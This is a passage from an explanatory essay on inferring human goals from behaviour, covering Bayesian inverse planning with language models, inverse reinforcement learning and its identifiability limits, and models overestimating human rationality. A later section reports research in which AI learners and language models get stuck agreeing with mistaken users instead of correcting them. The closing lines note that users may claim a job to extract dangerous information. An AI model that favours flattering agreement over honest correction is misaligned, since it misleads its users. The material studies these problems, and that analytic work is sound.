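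Several systems revise their lists. BED-LLM asks for varied candidates on every turn because language models tend to concentrate on a few. ROTE can replace programs that explain the behaviour badly, which helped early on when it had few programs but made little difference when it started with many. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) teach a robot from one to three demonstrations. A planner scores each proposed intention by how sensible it would make the demonstration, and the language model uses the scores to propose better ones. This raised the robot's success rate by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three, compared with planning by a similar model without this inference. Still, no number of revisions guarantees that the true goal will be proposed, and Gelpí and colleagues warn that the proposals may reflect stereotypes.

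Poor likelihoods are harder to detect. If the language model had put the probability that a tea drinker takes a bowl at 20% instead of 5%, tea would have been more probable than noodles, at 0.55 to 0.41, and nothing in the calculation would have looked wrong. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM's likelihoods can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. Using a planner avoids this kind of error but requires assuming that people plan the way it does.

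Small errors also build up. Suppose a person's actions fit two goals equally well, but the language model always rates each action 1.2 times as likely under one goal as under the other. After 20 actions, the program will have turned even odds into 38 to 1. Counting evidence twice has a similar effect. The robot's language model compared each candidate picture with all of the person's moves so far, so multiplying its output into a belief that already included the earlier moves would make the robot overconfident.

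Using less evidence can therefore improve accuracy. When AutoToM had to use every time step, it used almost twice as many tokens, and its accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to distracting details, although accumulated errors in the likelihoods would have the same effect.

### Do stronger models still need the program?

Most of the large gains came in tests of models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now far behind the best. LAIP's arithmetic was already unnecessary for GPT-4o, and Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models played 20 Questions as well alone as with an outside program. In the LIRAS experiments, o3 matched the program on most puzzles about a player collecting keys to reach a gem. But when the rules changed so that one key could open several doors, o3's correlation with human judgements was 0.52, compared with 0.75 for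 LIRAS. The case for the program is now strongest when computing the likelihood requires planning in an unfamiliar situation, though a current model might well write and run that planner itself.

Another drawback of the outside program is that it takes a lot of computation. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) reduces this by using separate models to supply a small set of alternatives suited to the situation, then running inference over only those. *MindZero* (2026) removes the explicit calculation. It trains a language model to output hypotheses about a user's goals and beliefs together with their posterior probabilities, which is amortised inference.

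An outside program still gives people a belief they can inspect and change. In the kitchen example, anyone can see that the bowl moved the posterior towards noodles, question the 0.05 and replace it. The forecast will then change by exactly the amount Bayes' rule requires, because the code always uses that rule to calculate it. When a language model reasons in writing, the belief it states may not have produced its decision. The program guarantees only the calculation, though. It doesn't show why the language model chose 0.05, and a model trained to output the posterior directly doesn't show that number at all.

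## What behaviour cannot reveal about goals

Even a program that applies Bayes' rule perfectly needs the right likelihoods to infer people's goals. Watching people for longer doesn't fully determine those likelihoods, because they depend on how people turn goals into actions, and an observer sees only the actions.

### Choosing badly on purpose

If the observer in the corridor example sets β to −1, the softmax formula favours the worse action. The observer then expects a coffee drinker to turn left, the shorter way to the coffee, with probability 0.12, and a tea drinker to turn left with probability 0.88. With the same prior of 0.3 for coffee, one left turn gives a posterior of 0.05 for coffee, compared with 0.76 when β = 1.

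Hardly anyone chooses drinks this way, but we can't rule it out from the stranger's turns. In the formula, β only appears multiplied by Q, the value of an action, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. In any building, a woman who wants coffee and favours actions that help her get it therefore behaves exactly like a woman who wants to avoid coffee and favours actions that work against that goal.

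Even a small suspicion that someone is perverse limits what the observer can learn about her goals. Suppose the observer gives β = −1 a prior probability of 10% and β = 1 the remaining 90%. A sensible coffee drinker and a perverse tea drinker are equally likely to turn left at this junction, so the odds between them stay at 0.27 to 0.07. The probability of coffee therefore never rises above 0.79, however often she turns left at junctions like this one. A junction where left is the shorter way to both machines would distinguish these two people, but no junction would distinguish the sensible coffee drinker from a perverse person who wants to avoid coffee.

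### Many goals for one behaviour

Researchers call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning. They write the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and try to recover it from behaviour. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) noted that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even if the person never makes a mistake. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. The paper's method picks the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

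Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change what the stranger prefers. Other ambiguity comes from seeing too few situations. If the coffee machine is next to a balcony, the stranger might be going out for air. Watching them in a building with the two at opposite ends would show which one they were heading for.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe another kind of ambiguity, which arises when the person might be making mistakes. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, the decision procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects the two, since a planner can simply ignore the goal and produce that behaviour. To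 get a likelihood, the observer has to average over planners:

P(behaviour | R) = Σ_p P(behaviour | R, p) × P(p)

Without a prior over planners, P(p), this likelihood is undefined. The table gives five explanations that all fit the stranger's behaviour.

| Goal | Planner |
|---|---|
| Coffee | Usually takes the shorter way |
| Avoiding coffee | The same planner with its choices reversed |
| Nothing at all | Produces these turns whatever the goal |
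| Making exactly these turns | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Avoiding exactly these turns | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

All five explanations give the same forecast of her next turn, so training a language model only to predict behaviour does not favour any of them. The choice matters a great deal to someone who wants to help her, because the first explanation suggests bringing her a coffee and the second suggests hiding the machine. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 proof that, if any reward function is possible, whatever an assistant does will lose at least half as much as the worst possible mistake under at least one reward function.

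### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the true goal

The natural response is that perverse planners are far-fetched and an observer should prefer simpler explanations. This principle, Occam's razor, works well in many other problems where the data fit too many hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A prior based on this measure typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program length.

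Any pair of planner and goal that fits the behaviour can be run to reproduce it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The last three pairs in the table come close to this minimum, because a few lines of code can build each of them from a description of the behaviour. The reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than the sensible one, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's goal from its opposite.

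The argument that the sensible pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a sensible account must specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes. Specifying these details would make the program longer than it needs to be to describe the behaviour. If they took 20 bits, the prior would favour a degenerate explanation by about a million to one, and no behaviour could change those odds because both explanations predict it equally well.

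Armstrong and Mindermann present this last step as a conjecture, and the argument depends on a "reasonable" programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation can be written as a single character, but that would only build the assumption about people into the language. Even if the conjecture is false, the goal and its opposite remain about equally simple.

### What the remedies assume

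People often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality, which they call normative assumptions, that they didn't learn from observing behaviour alone. Ruling out negative values of β is one example, and it is enough to eliminate the perverse coffee avoider. A language model could learn many such assumptions from text, which is full of people explaining and criticising one another's choices, but it would then also share people's errors about one another.

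Watching someone in several environments shows whether she wants coffee or the balcony, provided she has the same goal everywhere and either acts optimally or departs from optimal behaviour in a known way. If β might be negative, these observations can't separate a goal from its opposite, because a goal with β and the opposite goal with −β predict the same behaviour in every environment.

Researchers can infer the biases along with the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work from 2015 that used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. Later researchers learned the whole planner from data, but they had to assume that people behave roughly as the softmax model predicts, or use training examples in which the person's goal was already known.

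*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applies joint estimation to AI agents. Three open models played three games in which earning money could conflict with a partner's earnings, equality or the environment. The researchers estimated how much each agent valued these outcomes. They also estimated β, along with how much the agent discounted the future, how often it looked only one step ahead, its tendency to repeat itself and its rate of random choices. A small contribution to a shared fund could mean that an agent cared little about its partner or that it didn't think ahead, and the posterior assigns probability to both explanations.

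The agents had instructions to hold particular values, such as caring only about the environment, so the researchers could check the estimates against those values. Intended and estimated values correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games. The joint model also predicted new choices better than a model that estimated preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning.

One failure shows why it is hard to separate preferences from decision-making. Agents told to care only about the environment had estimated environmental weights of 0.88 and 0.99 in two games but 0.42 in the third, where both players drew on a shared resource. Taking too much in that game also reduced a player's own earnings, so restraint could come from either greed or concern for the environment. The researchers also excluded negative values of β from the start, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't establish a unique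 separation between preferences and decision-making.

Asking the stranger what she wants does not avoid these problems, because her answer is also behaviour and the observer still needs a likelihood for it. If she answers truthfully 95% of the time and says "coffee", the posterior for coffee rises from 0.3 to 0.89. If she gives the wrong answer 95% of the time, it falls to 0.02 instead. People's accounts of their own values also change with details such as the order of the questions.

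Even sincere answers may not predict what someone does when their goals conflict. Abels and colleagues gave language models simple choice tasks designed to reveal preferences, without instructions about values. The models valued a partner's payoff about as much as their own in those tasks, but when the same models played the games, the estimated weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes communication part of the problem by describing a game between a person who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't. Both are scored by the person's reward, so she has a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to watch, ask and check before it acts. This changes what the robot can expect from her behaviour, but the robot still needs a correct model of how she teaches. The game also assumes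 that she knows her own goal.

### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

All these remedies rely on a model of human behaviour that is only approximately right, and how much that matters depends on the error. Suppose an observer has watched the stranger so often that it knows she turns left 88% of the time. Under the softmax, the log odds of turning left, about 2, equal β times the difference in value between left and right. If the true β is 1 and the observer assumes 2, it will infer a difference of 1 instead of 2. It will still correctly infer that she prefers left, so the error affects only the scale. In the original example, a wrong β could reverse the conclusion because the observer had seen only one turn and had fixed the values in advance.

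A wrong assumption about patience is more serious. Suppose good coffee is worth 10 to the stranger and is ten minutes away, while poor coffee is worth 6 and is one minute away. She values things 10% less for each minute she has to wait, so the good coffee is worth 3.5 to her now and the poor coffee 5.4. With β = 1, she'll choose the poor coffee 87% of the time. An observer that knows the good coffee is worth 10 to her, but assumes she discounts by only 1% a minute, would have to conclude from those choices that the poor coffee is worth about 11 to her, and more data would make it more certain of this wrong answer.

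Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed that the softmax model tolerates a wrong β but not a wrong discount rate or a wrong idea of where actions lead. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concluded that very mild departures from the assumed model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how large the errors would be for ordinary people in ordinary situations.

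### Do language models expect people to be too rational?

Language models have systematically overestimated how closely people's choices follow average payoffs. In 2024, researchers showed GPT-4o and other models 9,831 pairs of gambles and asked which gamble in each pair a person would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions didn't closely follow either the rule or people's choices.

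The same study then had the models infer preferences from choices, such as whether someone who takes a sweet instead of two others wants it more than someone who takes it instead of one. GPT-4o's ranking of 47 such choices had a correlation of 0.95 with a rational Bayesian model and 0.97 with people's rankings. People also assume that others are more rational than they really are. A model can therefore agree almost perfectly with human judgements about what somebody wants while relying on a poor model of how people choose. This is a drawback of using human answers as the standard, as many theory-of-mind tests do.

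Somewhat later models made a similar error in the "beauty contest", a game that economists use to measure how many steps ahead people reason. In a common version, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best choice is 33. If they've all worked that out, the best choice is 22, and repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to zero. But if real people average 36, the winning number is 24, and a player who picks 3 has overestimated how many steps ahead the others reason.

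*Strategizing with AI* (2025) studied how language models play this game. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models including ChatGPT and Claude often lost to people by playing "too smart", expecting too much logic from opponents who ranged from first-year students to experienced scientists. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash among the models tested, so the problem wasn't limited to 2024 models.

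These results don't settle how current models represent people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximise expected gains by default in their own choices, but a model could do that and still predict people's mistakes correctly.

### Errors that feedback doesn't correct

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows how an assistant can watch its users' reactions and still fail to correct a wrong model of them. The learner in the paper either agrees with a user who is wrong or gives an honest correction, then sees whether the user approves. It assumes that if users approve of agreement with probability θ, they must approve of honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent users who like both.

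Suppose users approve of agreement 60% of the time and honesty 80% of the time. If the learner always agrees, it sees 60% approval, sets θ to 0.6 and concludes that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time. It therefore keeps agreeing and never sees evidence against this belief. If it had started out honest, it would have seen 80% approval and stayed honest.

Some experimenting isn't enough to free the learner. With a share π of agreeable answers, the best-fitting θ is:

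θ = π × 0.6 + (1 − π) × (1 − 0.8)

If the learner is honest in a fifth of its answers, θ is 0.52, so agreement still looks slightly better. Honesty has won approval at a higher rate, but the learner's model treats each approval of honesty only as evidence against agreement, and the many approvals of agreement outweigh it. The learner has to be honest more than a quarter of the time before its conclusion changes. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only stable outcome when honesty wins approval more than half the time and agreement less than half. For a learner with a correct model, they show that honesty only needs to win approval more often than agreement. This comparison slightly favours the second learner, because it already knows both approval rates. If it had to estimate them, it could also get stuck by never trying honesty.

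In a test of the theory, six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, each made 50 choices in a row with their last ten results in the prompt. The models mostly settled on honesty where the theory predicts it. They often got stuck on agreement when both honesty and agreement usually won approval, and they switched between the two most often when neither did. This switching is weak evidence that the models held the particular false belief in the theory, because a model that changed its answer after each disapproval would also switch most often there.

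### People who know someone is watching

So far, the stranger has ignored the observer. If she knows that someone is inferring her goal, she may choose her route partly for its effect on that person's beliefs. One way to represent this is to add a term to the softmax formula:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × [Q(action) + λ × log P_obs(goal | action)])

P_obs is the probability the observer will assign to her true goal after seeing the action, if the observer thinks she is ignoring them. She wants to be understood if λ is positive and to mislead if it is negative. The table uses the original prior and β = 1. The last column is the correct posterior for an observer who knows λ.

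| The stranger | P(left), if coffee | P(left), if tea | Posterior for coffee after a left turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the observer (λ = 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Wants to be understood (λ = 1) | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Wants to mislead (λ = −1) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Badly wants to mislead (λ = −2) | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

If she wants an observer to know her goal, the same left turn is stronger evidence, because someone who wanted tea would take more care not to turn left. A robot can also choose movements that make its goal clear. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion, which people expect when they know the robot's goal, from legible motion, which makes the goal clear when they don't know it. To show which of two nearby objects it is reaching for, a robot arm can swing wide of the other one, although the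 direct path would be more efficient. An observer who expects only efficient paths might think the detour is a mistake.

At λ = −1, coffee and tea drinkers turn left equally often, so the turn is no evidence of her goal and the posterior for coffee stays at the prior of 0.3. If she wants more strongly to mislead, a left turn becomes evidence for tea, much as it was when β was −1. An observer who doesn't suspect her will still put coffee at 0.76 and will usually be wrong. An observer who knows her motive avoids this error only until she realises that the observer knows it. She can then plan around that knowledge, and the observer may anticipate this too.

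When an assistant acts on what it infers about people, they have a reason to influence what it infers, just as adaptive players in the prisoner's dilemma gave their opponents a reason to extort them. Someone who wants dangerous information may claim to be a nurse or a teacher, while a nurse with a legitimate question may mention her job to help the assistant understand why she is asking.
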